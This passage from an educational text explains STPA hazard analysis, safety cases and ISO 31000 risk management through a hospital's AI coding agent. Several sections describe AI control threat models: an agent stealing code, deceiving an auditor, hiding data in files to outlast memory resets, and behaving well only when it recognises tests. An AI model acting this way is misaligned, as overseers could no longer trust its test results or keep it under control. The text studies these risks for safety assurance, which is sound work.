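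- **The controller provides it, and this causes a hazard.** The brakes engage during a normal take-off, or brake too weakly during a landing.
- **It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The brakes engage several seconds late after touchdown.
- **It stops too soon or lasts too long.** The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down enough.

An analyst has to describe the situation as well as the action, because braking is safe on landing but dangerous during take-off. An unsafe action belongs on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, the pilots might be able to override the automatic brakes, but engineers would still want to stop the brakes from engaging during take-off.

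For the fourth step, analysts need to know each controller's process model, the information or beliefs about the system on which it bases decisions. In Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction 2024*, the false signal causes the lander's process model to wrongly show the spacecraft on the ground. Similarly, a person may make a sensible decision based on an outdated report.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and more, at lower cost. But they developed STPA, and the evidence they cite includes presentations at workshops about it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

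### A worked example: the appointment software

The hospital's analyst starts with one loss, the death or injury of a patient. The hazard is that a patient with an urgent referral has no valid appointment. This doesn't always lead to the loss, since the patient may ring the hospital to ask what has happened. In the worst case, the disease progresses quickly and the patient assumes that hearing nothing means nothing is wrong.

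Next comes the control structure, which the analyst could write as a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | The reviewer's work | Set release deadlines and the hours available for review | The number of changes released |
| Human reviewer | The coding agent | Assigns tasks and blocks changes | The proposed code, the agent's summary and test results |
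| Coding agent | The appointment software | Merges changes at six in the evening | Test results |
| Appointment software | Patients' bookings | Creates, moves and cancels appointments | Referrals and clerks' entries |

Managers belong in the table because the deadlines they set affect how carefully the reviewer can work. The table also shows that booking clerks, who are likely to be the first to notice missing appointments, report problems to a help desk, and none of those reports reach the reviewer.

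The analyst then goes through the control actions and finds two that could lead to the hazard:

- The reviewer does not block a change that cancels urgent appointments.
- The agent merges a change to the booking rules before the reviewer has finished checking it.

In the first case the reviewer fails to provide a control action that the situation requires. In the second, the agent acts too early.

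A loss scenario explains how these might happen. The managers have promised that patients can reschedule appointments online from Monday. On Friday the reviewer has 40 changes to check, including one the agent describes as "removes duplicate bookings". The reviewer asked for this change, and it passes every test. But the new rule treats any two bookings for the same patient in one week as duplicates and cancels the later one. A patient who has a blood test on Tuesday and an urgent scan on Thursday loses the scan.

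The reviewer reads the summary, believes the change affects only true duplicates, and moves on to the rescheduling code. At six o'clock the agent merges everything the reviewer hasn't blocked. On Monday a clerk notices that scans are missing and tells the help desk, which starts looking for a fault in the scanning department's calendar.

The analyst can derive a constraint from this scenario: **a change to the booking rules must not go live until the reviewer has approved it, whatever the release deadline.** This stops the agent from treating silence as permission. It doesn't stop a tired reviewer from approving the change after reading only the summary, so the analyst has to repeat the third step for the new control action, "approve". STPA often takes several rounds because a safeguard can introduce new unsafe actions.

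A test of the model alone could miss most of this. The agent did not game its reward or deceive anyone, and it would look honest and competent in an evaluation that used the same definition of a duplicate. A hidden test could catch the bad rule if it included a patient with two appointments in one week, but a booking clerk is more likely to think of that case than someone who studies models. No test of the model would reveal the reviewer's workload on Friday, the managers' promise or the missing link between the clerks and the reviewer.

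### Studies of hazard analysis for AI

Researchers have studied whether these methods suit AI by interviewing practitioners and by trying the methods on particular systems. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA, then asked how the interviewee might apply it to a system they had assessed before.

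Most reactions were favourable. Interviewees said the methods would bring order to work that their companies did inconsistently, and they liked that STPA begins with the people who could be harmed. They thought FMEA covered too little of how people use a system. Some worried that an STPA diagram would oversimplify social relations, and many doubted that their employers would adopt either method. Product teams gain from launching products, not from delaying them to look for hazards. One product manager said that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person into these companies".

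These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large technology companies in North America. The interviews were too short to cover loss scenarios properly, which may be the hardest part of STPA. The interviews show that practitioners could see a use for the methods, but not that the methods find hazards in AI systems. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with only eight interviewees, was less encouraging and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

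*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023) applied both methods to the development and use of image generators. It found failures and hazards that posed social and ethical risks, although neither method was designed to identify such risks.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then tried STPA on three different systems. The first was a Dutch statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project in which a learning algorithm adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin without human approval. The third was artists' use of image generators to plan videos. The lead author did the analyses using published work, meetings with developers, interviews and a workshop, and checked the results with subject experts.

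The four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt them. They added losses such as those of creativity and privacy to the usual deaths and injuries. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure could change. Doctors remain in control when a hospital only offers them the sepsis warning, but the model in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Something similar could happen with the appointment software if the reviewer approved whatever the agent's summary recommended.

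Many of the hazards were organisational. Developers of image generators might receive incomplete safety requirements, or have too little time to meet them before a deadline. They also often used datasets that another team had collected earlier, and had no way to report problems to that team. PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is a guideline based on these lessons.

The case studies show that a careful analyst can get plausible results by using STPA on AI, but not that STPA works better than other methods, because no second team analysed the same systems with a different one. The lead author also conducted the analyses behind the guideline, so someone who knew the method less well might have found fewer hazards.

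Mylius's study is closer to alignment researchers' concerns. He analysed an imaginary AI company whose research agent can access valuable code and might try to send it outside the company. The company uses "AI control", which in alignment means safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to defeat them. In STPA, "control" means any attempt to direct a person or process, including a manager's deadline, so an alignment graduate could easily misread the title of a control diagram.

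Mylius focused on one of 18 hazards and developed loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important research project. The security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that a malicious program is safe, partly because the company does not rotate its auditors. The agent could also hide information in ordinary files and retrieve it after the company resets the agent's memory.

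The delayed shutdown is a good example of what STPA adds. An evaluation could show that the monitoring system detects every theft, but the company would still lose its code if nobody with enough authority acted on the alarm.

Mylius compared his findings with an existing sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). He found causes that the sketch did not state explicitly, but the sketch was never meant to be complete, so the comparison was an easy test. He acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The company in his analysis was also hypothetical, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

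Such a trial may take little staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the figures come from Google.

### Does hazard analysis work for a general-purpose model?

Several practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed doubted that these methods could handle a model with many uses or no defined use. FMEA begins with a list of functions. A brake has a few, but a large language model can write a booking rule, a poem or a fraudulent email, and its developers can't list everything customers will ask of it. One research scientist pointed out that functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, so an analyst can't examine them one by one like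 the parts of a tyre.

A fault tree that uses test results as probabilities could also be badly wrong if the model acts strategically. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, because a valve doesn't behave differently when someone is watching. But a model that recognises tests might behave well in all of them and wait to misbehave until its reviewer is away.

Safety engineers can reply that they don't need to analyse everything a model could do. In their study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues drew one boundary around the creation and publication of a particular image, because "use of the platform" was too vague to analyse. The hospital can likewise limit its analysis to what the agent can do to the appointment software and through it.

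This reply works better for the hospital than for the company that sells the model. A developer with thousands of customers can't analyse each use in detail. It can analyse the parts it controls, such as the choice of training data, the release decision and monitoring after release, but some hazards will be visible only to its customers.

Analysts using STPA do not have to assume that a controller obeys commands or that its feedback is true, so they can model a deceptive agent as a controller that sends false reports. Mylius's scenarios about the auditor and the hidden files show that analysts can include such strategic behaviour without changing the method. They also examine worst cases instead of average ones, so they don't need to estimate how often a model will deceive people.

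But the method only directs analysts to places where something could go wrong. Leveson and Thomas claim that their four categories cover every possible kind of unsafe control action, but they don't claim that analysts will think of every reason for one. An analyst who didn't know that a model could hide information in files might explain a failed memory reset as an ordinary software bug and stop there. A good hazard analysis of an AI agent probably requires some knowledge of alignment.

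Models also change after release. A supplier may update the hospital's agent so that it can edit the patient database, which the first analysis did not consider. PHASE has analysts look for cases where the existing safeguards no longer cover new abilities or uses. The hospital would have to revise its analysis after such an update, and the record linking each action to its hazards would help it find the parts to change.

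The objection is a good reason not to rely on a list of functions or on failure rates from tests. It is a weaker objection to STPA if the analysts can describe a particular use and know how models misbehave. Analysts with neither kind of knowledge could complete every step and still miss the most serious hazard.

### What an alignment graduate would still have to learn

An alignment graduate already has some of this skill. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques to see which of seven failure modes they share. It shows why this matters with a calculation much like the fault tree for the appointment software. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. A graduate who understands this should quickly see why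 a deadline that affects both the agent's work and the reviewer's is dangerous.

Graduates also know that a system can satisfy its specification without doing what people wanted, as happened with the duplicate bookings. They can question a clean test result and imagine how an agent might get around a safeguard. This would help them with the third and fourth steps of STPA, especially where the controller is an AI agent.

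People trained in alignment would mainly need to learn how to analyse the organisation around the model. Dung and Mai leave most social and organisational factors out of their comparison to keep it focused, though one of their failure modes is that developers may be unwilling to accept the trade-offs safety requires. An STPA analyst would have to make this more specific by identifying, for example, which manager can overrule the reviewer, what that manager knows at the time and who could object.

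Much of that information comes from talking to people. At the hospital, the analyst would have to agree on the losses with doctors and patients, find out what the reviewer actually does on a Friday afternoon, and ask the clerks what they do when an appointment disappears. The analyst would then have to write constraints that a software team could follow and an outsider could check. Interviewing the clerks may be the least familiar part of the job for a graduate who has spent months studying deceptive models.

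## Writing a safety case

The hazard analysis gives the hospital a list of ways an urgent patient could lose an appointment, and a rule that the reviewer must approve any change to the booking rules before it goes live. Someone still has to decide whether this is enough to let the coding agent work on the live program. A safety case gives that person an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use in this hospital.

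*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Elsewhere, engineers mostly had to show that they had followed a prescribed code. Kelly (2003) describes how responsibility in Europe then shifted to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. Much of the skill in writing a safety case is deciding what needs to be proved, since the engineer has no prescribed list to work through.

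### Claims, evidence and what connects them

A safety case starts from a claim. "The appointment software is safe" is a bad claim because nobody could say what would count against it. The hospital could instead claim that **at most one in 100 of the agent's changes goes live and leaves an urgently referred patient without a valid appointment**. In this example, the managers set that limit before anyone ran a test.

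The evidence is anything the writer can point to, such as test results, logs or notes from an interview with a booking clerk. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is easy to leave out because the connection often looks obvious. But if the evidence comes from tests in March and the claim covers changes the agent will make in November, the writer has to explain why the March results should still apply.

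The context limits the claim to one version of the agent, one program, and one reviewer with a certain number of hours. Assumptions are statements the writer relies on without proving them, for instance that clerks enter referrals correctly. Safety engineers use the term "defeaters" for doubts that could defeat the claim. A defeater may be a reason to think that the claim is false or that the evidence has little to do with it. A writer who finds a serious defeater can answer it, weaken the claim, or advise against the release.

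### Model cards, system cards and test results

The agent's supplier may already provide documents about its safety. A model card describes a model, including its intended uses and its scores on standard tests. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Feakins and colleagues describe system cards as outlining potential risks and how the developer reduced them. They see an implicit safety argument in this, but readers have to work it out for themselves. A table of test results helps readers even less, because it seldom includes a limit on what is acceptable.

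Even if all these documents were accurate, the hospital still wouldn't know whether to release the agent. The supplier wrote the system card for every customer and knows nothing about a help desk that fails to pass the clerks' complaints to the reviewer. Whoever writes a safety case commits to a conclusion about one use, and other people can then look for the weakest step in the argument. The hospital can cite the system card as evidence, but only for claims about the model.

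### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a diagram. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main symbols. The table uses them in a small argument about the coding agent.

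| Element | Symbol | The hospital's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | **G1:** At most one in 100 of the agent's changes goes live and leaves an urgent patient without a valid appointment |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | **C1:** The current version of the agent, the appointment software, and a reviewer who must approve each change |
| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | **S1:** Argue from trials on a copy of the program to the live program |
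| Justification | Oval marked J | **J1:** The hospital can't experiment on real patients' bookings |
| Supporting goals | Rectangles | **G2:** Under trial conditions, the rate of harmful changes is at most 1%. **G3:** The trials resemble the agent's real work. **G4:** The agent behaves in real use as it does in trials |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | **Sn1:** Results of 300 trials, for G2. **Sn2:** A comparison of the trial tasks with last year's change requests, for G3 |
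| Assumption | Oval marked A | **A1:** The clerk who checks each trial notices every missing appointment |

A solid-headed arrow runs from each goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to its context, assumptions or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can end up supporting itself. G4 has no evidence yet, so the writer marks it with a hollow diamond to show that this line of argument is undeveloped.

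The writer could have moved G4 into an oval and called it an assumption. The standard would permit this because it defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. But the diagram would then look finished, and a busy manager might never ask about G4. Deciding what a writer can reasonably assume takes more judgement than learning the diagram's shapes.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing an argument does not make it true. This diagram rests on the assertion that G2, G3 and G4 together are enough to establish G1. A reviewer can test that assertion by trying to think of a case where all three hold and patients still lose their appointments. The standard recommends this kind of critical questioning, and its 2021 version added a way to draw the challenges. The German research institute fortiss has a machine-readable version of the notation in which a defeater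 can be directed at any element, including the context or a piece of evidence.

### Three hundred clean trials

For each trial, the hospital's test team gives the agent a change request and a copy of the appointment software filled with invented patients. The reviewer approves or blocks the change as usual. A clerk then checks whether every urgent patient still has a valid appointment. The team runs 300 trials and finds no harmful change.

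This doesn't show that the rate is zero. If one change in 200 were harmful, the team would still have a 22% chance of seeing 300 clean trials in a row. So statisticians ask how high the rate could be before such a run became surprising. If *p* is the chance that a change is harmful, the chance that 300 independent changes are all harmless is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. They set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

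(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result, about 1%, is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials quickly gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test programme in 20 would produce a result this clean. The 95% therefore describes how often the method would mislead people, not the probability that this agent is safe.

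The bound just meets the managers' limit, but the limit may look less sensible given that, at 40 changes a week, a rate of 1% means about 20 harmful changes a year. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 clean trials. It might do better with a different kind of evidence. For example, the hospital could search every night for urgent referrals without an appointment, which would catch many harmful changes before a patient missed anything. The safety case would then need a new goal about how well the search works.

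### How the argument fails

The calculation is correct only if the trials are a fair sample of the agent's work. If every serious fault that goes live is counted as harmful, the figures in the fault tree for the appointment software imply that 0.025% of changes are harmful on ordinary days, but 2.4% are harmful on days with a release deadline.

If the team ran all its trials on ordinary days, it would have a 93% chance of seeing no failure. But if the agent makes half its changes on deadline days, the real failure rate is about 1.2%, above the limit. More trials on ordinary days would only make the team more confident in an estimate that is too low.

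The trials can also be too similar. A team that ran 30 requests ten times each would learn a lot about those requests but little about others. If none of the invented patients had two appointments in the same week, no number of trials would expose the rule that mistook a scan for a duplicate booking. The clerk may also miss harmful changes, and if she notices only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 2%.

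The trials are weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested. The invented patients may have unusually short medical histories, for example, and no one phones to complain about the copy of the program. Suppose the agent recognises 270 of the 300 trials and takes extra care in those. Only the other 30 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and no failures in 30 trials gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on the failure rate. If it recognises every trial, the results put no limit on the failure rate in real use, however many trials are run.

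The test team would not know which of these situations applied. Apollo Research faced this uncertainty when Claude 4.6 repeatedly output statements that it was probably being tested. Aircraft engineers don't have to consider whether a wing behaves differently when it is tested, so the standard methods for writing safety cases offer little help with G4.

### Alignment knowledge and assurance craft

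Someone who knows alignment research would be the best person to work on G4. They could remove the clues that mark a trial, then tell the agent that some tasks are tests and see whether its behaviour changes. They could also run the trial on real requests, holding back each merge until a clerk has checked the result. The agent might still behave differently once the checking stopped, but it would have fewer clues that it was in a trial.

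Alignment knowledge also helps people interpret others' results. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut a model's scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues give this as an example of risk reduction and describe the remaining scheming as a risk the developer may accept. An alignment researcher would first ask whether the model schemes less or has become better at recognizing the tests.

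The same researcher could still write a poor safety case. To support G3, someone has to go through last year's change requests and count those that arrived just before a deadline. Someone also has to connect each claim to a hazard, make sure the clerk's workload leaves her time to check properly, and word G1 so that no manager reads it as permission to use the agent for drug doses. Supporting G2 is mostly a statistician's job. When the supplier updates the agent, the assurance worker has to know which parts of the argument relied on the old version.

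The alignment researcher and the assurance worker would need to decide together what to do if G4 stays undeveloped. The researcher can explain how weak the evidence is, and the assurance worker may know of a narrower use that it does support, such as changes to the calendar's appearance that can't cancel a booking.

A single confidence score for the whole case is hard to justify. If the hospital were 95% confident in G2, 90% in G3 and 80% in G4, it could multiply these to get 68%. But the 95% comes from trials and is not the same sort of number as an expert's hunch about the agent, and doubts about G3 and G4 may have a common cause. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents of these techniques usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer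 rather than a controlled experiment. Telling the managers that nobody has yet supported G4 would be more useful than giving them the 68% figure.

### How the method reached frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers give a structured rationale for why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues made a similar proposal, but acknowledged that it was largely unclear what such a case would look like. Both groups noted that established industries use safety cases. The AI Security Institute added safety cases to its research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

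A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template in 2024 for the argument from inability, applied to cyberattacks. If tests show that a model can't carry out a serious attack, the developer doesn't need to know much about its goals, as long as it isn't hiding its abilities. But the argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. It would also be useless to the hospital, because an agent that can change the booking rules, as the hospital wants, is also able to break them.

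The argument that a model would not try is the hardest to support. Balesni and colleagues (2024) assumed that the model was misaligned and did not argue from its good intentions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses this as a conservative assumption. Some users, however, can't avoid arguing that the model would not try. The hospital's G4 is a small version of this argument, because the hospital relies on the agent to work as carefully when nobody is testing it as it does during tests.

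Researchers at the AI Security Institute later built more sketches and templates on Clymer's categories. These are useful for learning the form of an argument. But someone writing a sketch can leave the difficult parts incomplete, while a developer with a release date has to complete them or explain why it hasn't. The developers' frameworks are promises about how they will make decisions, so they can't replace a full case, with its evidence, that outsiders could check for flaws.

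### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think the literature on frontier AI has adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that the success of safety cases in dangerous industries supports using them for AI only if AI developers adopt the practices that made them work there.

One of those practices is to begin early. In traditional industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues focus instead on the decision to deploy a model, although they note that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. At the hospital, a writer who starts after the agent is running can describe how the reviewer checks its changes, but starting before the purchase would have let them ask whether the agent needed the power to merge changes at all.

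Engineers usually list the hazards first and then divide the argument among them, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes. In a safety case for a frontier model, the writer may instead start from what the model can do. This is understandable when a developer can't foresee every use, but it makes gaps harder to notice. One remedy is Mylius's systematic way of building the argument from the results of an STPA. The hospital's writer would take each unsafe control action, such as approving a change after reading only its summary, and show what prevents it or limits the harm.

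The definition of harm is also disputed. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once the harm it causes reaches that scale, and who would decide. A developer can reasonably write one case about catastrophes and leave smaller harms to another, but a customer who reads "safe" may assume it covers a cancer missed on a scan.

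Some of the criticism is about drafting. Feakins and colleagues found that the cyber inability template, which uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Leaving out the argument is not always a mistake, since another notation, GSN, allows a goal to rest directly on a solution. The omission matters here because no set of failed attacks can show that the risk is zero.

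Their own example has some of the same problem. It is a GSN argument whose top goal is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this goal between two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for each they cite controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a clear improvement on a case that begins at release, because a reader can see which stage has no evidence. But the top goal is almost as absolute as the claim they criticise, and two hazardous events are far too few to support it. They present the example as a basic illustration and leave its development to later work.

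Alignment researchers have objections too. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers part of the objection, but a writer whose employer has already announced the release date is still under pressure. Safety engineers have argued about that pressure for much longer than AI researchers have.

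### The Nimrod and paper safety

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been judged safe in a lengthy safety case from 2004–05.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. His paper *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) recounts that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

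Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the inquiry's explanation that the people involved treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. The hospital could make the same assumption after 300 clean trials and stop looking for reasons the next change might be different.

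Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused once signed. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. Consultants wrote cases about aircraft they might never have visited. A consultant at the hospital could likewise draw an elegant diagram without meeting the booking clerks, who know that one patient often has two appointments in a week.

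Haddon-Cave nonetheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed services write short, readable cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's presentation *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

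The inquiry also judged that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. The accident therefore shows poor practice more than it refutes the method. But defenders of safety cases can't excuse every bad one this way, because a method that organisations often use badly is itself flawed. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already made the criticism in Haddon-Cave's list, finding that safety cases were bureaucratic and relied too much on outside experts.

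### Confirmation bias and faulty logic

Nancy Leveson, who co-developed STPA, has a more fundamental objection, which is that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Under that definition, the writer knows the conclusion from the start. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

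Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe what engineers must do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process isn't open to confirmation bias, because developers don't choose what to tell the regulator. Peter Ladkin (2014), of the University of Bielefeld, asked in the same thread why, then, the bias did not affect the engineers who assess civil aircraft. Another contributor to the list reported in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that companies submit the same material for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators. The contributor saw no systematic bias in the assessors.

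This is testimony from experienced people, but nobody in the exchange compared outcomes. Leveson's confidence in required processes also seems too strong. An engineer can follow every step of a process and still record only the convenient findings, and the Nimrod inquiry criticised work done only for compliance. Leveson herself lists a focus on compliance among the reasons safety efforts waste money, in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*.

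Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They say other objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That premise may be closer to the truth for frontier AI if developers follow the early proposals and write the case for a finished model.

Even without bias, people make mistakes in reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three real safety cases. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in a case for flying aircraft closer together vertically, 14 in a preliminary case for European air traffic management, and two in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

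In the first case, the writers claimed that the training for flight crews was valid and gave four reasons, three of which stated only that someone had specified the training. In the air traffic case, the writers argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested the agent and the reviewer separately but not how the agent's summaries affect the reviewer's attention.

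The study is limited because the researchers expected to find fallacies, examined only three cases, and judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Only four of the 29 fallacies were marked by both reviewers, partly because one reviewer stopped flagging a mistake that recurred throughout. This weakens the count, but it also suggests that a single reviewer may miss a lot.

Greenwell and colleagues turned the results into a list of 33 fallacies for people with no training in logic. The fallacies include using a sample that is too small or unrepresentative and ignoring available evidence against a claim. A course could teach students in an afternoon to use such a list on a weak safety case, but teaching them to write a strong one would take longer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that published criticisms of the method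 include a lack of guidance on constructing effective arguments.

It is still uncertain whether all this effort makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" because it is mostly interviews and accounts of individual projects. They point out that the same is true of most safety activities, since hardly any company would pay to assure one system twice as an experiment. The sensible comparison is between a safety case and whatever else the same money could buy, which for the hospital might be another reviewer on Fridays.

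Kelly, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, thought that organisations too often had someone to write the safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. Alignment graduates are used to questioning clean test results, so they might be better prepared to challenge a case than to write one. At the hospital, they would probably examine G4 first but be less likely to ask who was on duty during the trials.

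## Managing risk under a formal framework

A safety case can show that the coding agent stays within a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. The hospital's managers allowed one harmful change in 100, or about 20 a year. They never discussed whether 20 was tolerable, who had the authority to accept it, or what to do if the real figure was higher. A risk management framework is an organisation's set procedure for identifying, analysing, judging, treating and monitoring risks. People who follow one have to settle these questions early.

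### The cycle in ISO 31000

ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), which most practitioners know as ISO 31000, covers any kind of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so the risks an organisation considers depend on which objectives it lists. A hospital that listed only its budget could follow the procedure without considering harm to patients.

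ISO/IEC 23894 is the companion guide for AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2023), which publishes it jointly with ISO, says it is for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. TrustThink's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 Information Technology* (2025) describes the guide as following ISO 31000 and covering an AI system's whole life, from design and data collection to decommissioning. The hospital would therefore have to plan for the supplier's updates and for the day it stops using the agent. Both standards offer only guidance, and ISO does not allow certification against ISO 31000, which it marked for revision in October 2024 and whose wording may therefore change.

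The cycle starts with the organisation setting criteria for how much risk it is prepared to take, and of what type. A risk acceptance criterion is the level of risk, fixed in advance, above which nobody may use the system. The organisation then identifies the risks, and the hospital already has its hazard analysis for this step. It analyses each risk by estimating how likely and how serious the consequences are, given the controls already in place. ISO warns that a control may not have the effect people assume. The organisation then compares the result with the criterion and decides whether to leave things as they are, study the risk further, treat it, or rethink the objective.

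To treat the risk, the hospital could avoid it by not using the agent, remove its source by taking away the agent's power to merge changes, or reduce the likelihood or consequences of a harmful change. ISO also counts buying insurance and knowingly keeping the risk as treatment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) excludes these last two because neither reduces harm. That seems right for the hospital, since insurance would compensate a patient's family but wouldn't find the missing scan. Someone still has to accept the residual risk, meaning whatever remains after safeguards are in place, and ISO expects the organisation to record and monitor it.

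ISO wants organisations to name risk owners, people with the accountability and authority to manage a risk, but lets each organisation decide how to divide the rest of the work. The hospital could divide the work like this.

| Step | Question | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | How many harmful changes a year are too many? | The board | A signed criterion, dated before the trials |
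| Identify | How could an urgent patient lose an appointment? | The hazard analyst, after talking to clerks and reviewers | An entry in the risk register |
| Analyse | How many harmful changes could go live? | The head of testing | The calculation and its assumptions |
| Judge | Does that number meet the criterion? | The medical director, who owns the risk | A dated decision with reasons |
| Treat | What will reduce the number, and by when? | The medical director | A treatment plan and the residual risk |
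| Monitor | Do the assumptions still hold? | The risk manager, who can go to the board | A monthly log and an annual review |

### From 100 harmful changes to one

Suppose the hospital wants the agent to maintain every program that handles referrals and appointments, which means about 10,000 changes a year. The board decides that the old limit was too loose. Its new criterion is that **the hospital should expect no more than one harmful change a year to go live**. As before, a change is harmful if it leaves an urgently referred patient without a valid appointment.

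This time the team tests the agent without a reviewer and finds no harmful change in 300 trials, which again gives an upper bound of about 1%. The agent could therefore produce up to 100 harmful changes a year. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 10 go live:

10,000 changes × 0.01 harmful × 0.10 missed = 10 a year

The true number may be much lower, but the board asked for evidence that it is no more than one a year, and the evidence shows only that it is no more than ten. The medical director should record that the hospital has not shown that the agent meets the criterion. This does not mean that the agent is unsafe, and it leaves two ways forward.

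The hospital could improve the review until it catches 99% of harmful changes:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 a year

It would need evidence for the 99%, for example by hiding faults in ordinary changes and counting how many the reviewers find. To support that figure, the reviewers would have to catch about 300 hidden faults without missing one. Even the original 90% would require them to catch about 30 without a miss.

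Alternatively, the team could run about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would lower the bound on the agent's failure rate to 0.1%:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 1 a year

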